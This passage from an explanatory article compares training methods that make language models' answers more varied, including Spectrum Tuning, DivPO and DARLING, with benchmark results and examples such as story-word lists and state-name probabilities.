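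Models trained with Spectrum Tuning are much worse at ordinary chat than standard chat models. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, the tuned Gemma model won 5.9% of comparisons, while Google's chat version won 53.8%. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about form, the tuned model scored 0.41 and the chat version 0.81. The tuned model scored close to its base model in both tests, so the method makes a base model easier to direct but doesn't produce a replacement for a chat model.

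### Preference training that rewards variety

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, or DivPO, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep DPO's loss but choose different pairs of answers. They sample many answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and select a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The preferred answer is the least common one in the high-scoring group, and the rejected answer is the most common one in the low-scoring group. An answer can count as uncommon if the model gave it a low probability, if it contains words that are rare among the other answers, or if a judge model classifies it as uncommon.

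This reverses two of the pressures that favour common answers. A good but uncommon answer becomes the target, and the rejected answer is usually a common one. In the sea example, rejecting "blue" made "pewter" slightly more likely.

Lanchantin and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to suggest five words for a story with a given title. Training with DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than training with ordinary DPO, but the reward model's score was 6.4% lower. The gain was smaller when the original chat model turned the suggested words into full stories, because most words in a story come from the model that writes it. Stories based on DivPO's words contained about 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their score was 2% lower.

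DARLING, a method from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model for variety as well as quality. It samples several answers to a prompt and uses a trained classifier to find those that mean the same thing. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. For example, if two of four jokes are the same, each of those two differs from two of the other three. If each has a quality score of 0.9, its reward is 0.6, while a unique joke with a quality score of 0.7 gets the full 0.7.

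The reward therefore depends on what else the model writes, which is what Paul Christiano found missing from ordinary reward models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| | AlpacaEval 2 wins | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before further training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING scored highest on both quality and variety, so these tests show no loss of quality. In this comparison, DivPO left the model less varied than before, but it preserved much more variety than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

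One published example suggests that DARLING can make a model worse at following instructions. A user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The 70B chat model replied "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it named three different shops over four replies, but each reply added a long explanation that the user had asked it to leave out.

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) extends the goal to agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Its method trains them to keep several successful courses of action instead of just one. The paper also describes versions of DPO that treat similarly good answers as ties, so that training doesn't arbitrarily favor one of them.

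### Tests that come close to unusual words

Nearly all of these tests measure how much a model's answers differ from each other. None reports how much probability the recovered model gives to unusual words in human text, but three results come close to showing this.

The first concerns the names of US states. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with their probabilities, averaged the results of ten trials, and compared them with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large collection of pretraining text. The KL divergence was only 0.12, so the stated probabilities were fairly close to the frequencies in the text, including those of less common states. When they asked directly for a state, California made up about 95% of the answers. However, the model's ability to state these probabilities when asked doesn't show that it would use a rare name more often in ordinary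 writing.

DivPO did change which words a model wrote. Lanchantin and colleagues list all the words from 16 sets of suggestions for the title "The Eyes of the World". The DPO model used 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO model used 58, none more than five times, including "perspicacious", "obsidian" and "ennui". The average reward was the same for both models. This is only one title, and the models were asked for a list of words, so the result doesn't show whether the DivPO model would choose such words well in a sentence.

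Sorensen and colleagues provide the only evidence here from text that the models didn't write. They measured the loss on 11 held-out collections of text. On one of these, a collection of prompts that users had sent to chatbots, the average loss per prompt was 69.4 for the base version of Gemma 3 12B, 117 for the chat version and 70.2 after Spectrum Tuning. Spectrum Tuning started from the base version, so it avoided the drop in probability rather than reversing it.

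The researchers also applied Spectrum Tuning to existing chat models. Averaged over the three families, the chat models' loss on free text was about 30% higher than the base models' before this extra training and about 5% higher after it. Much of the lost probability on such text can therefore be recovered, at least when the prompt uses the new format. But unusual words could account for much of the remaining 5%.
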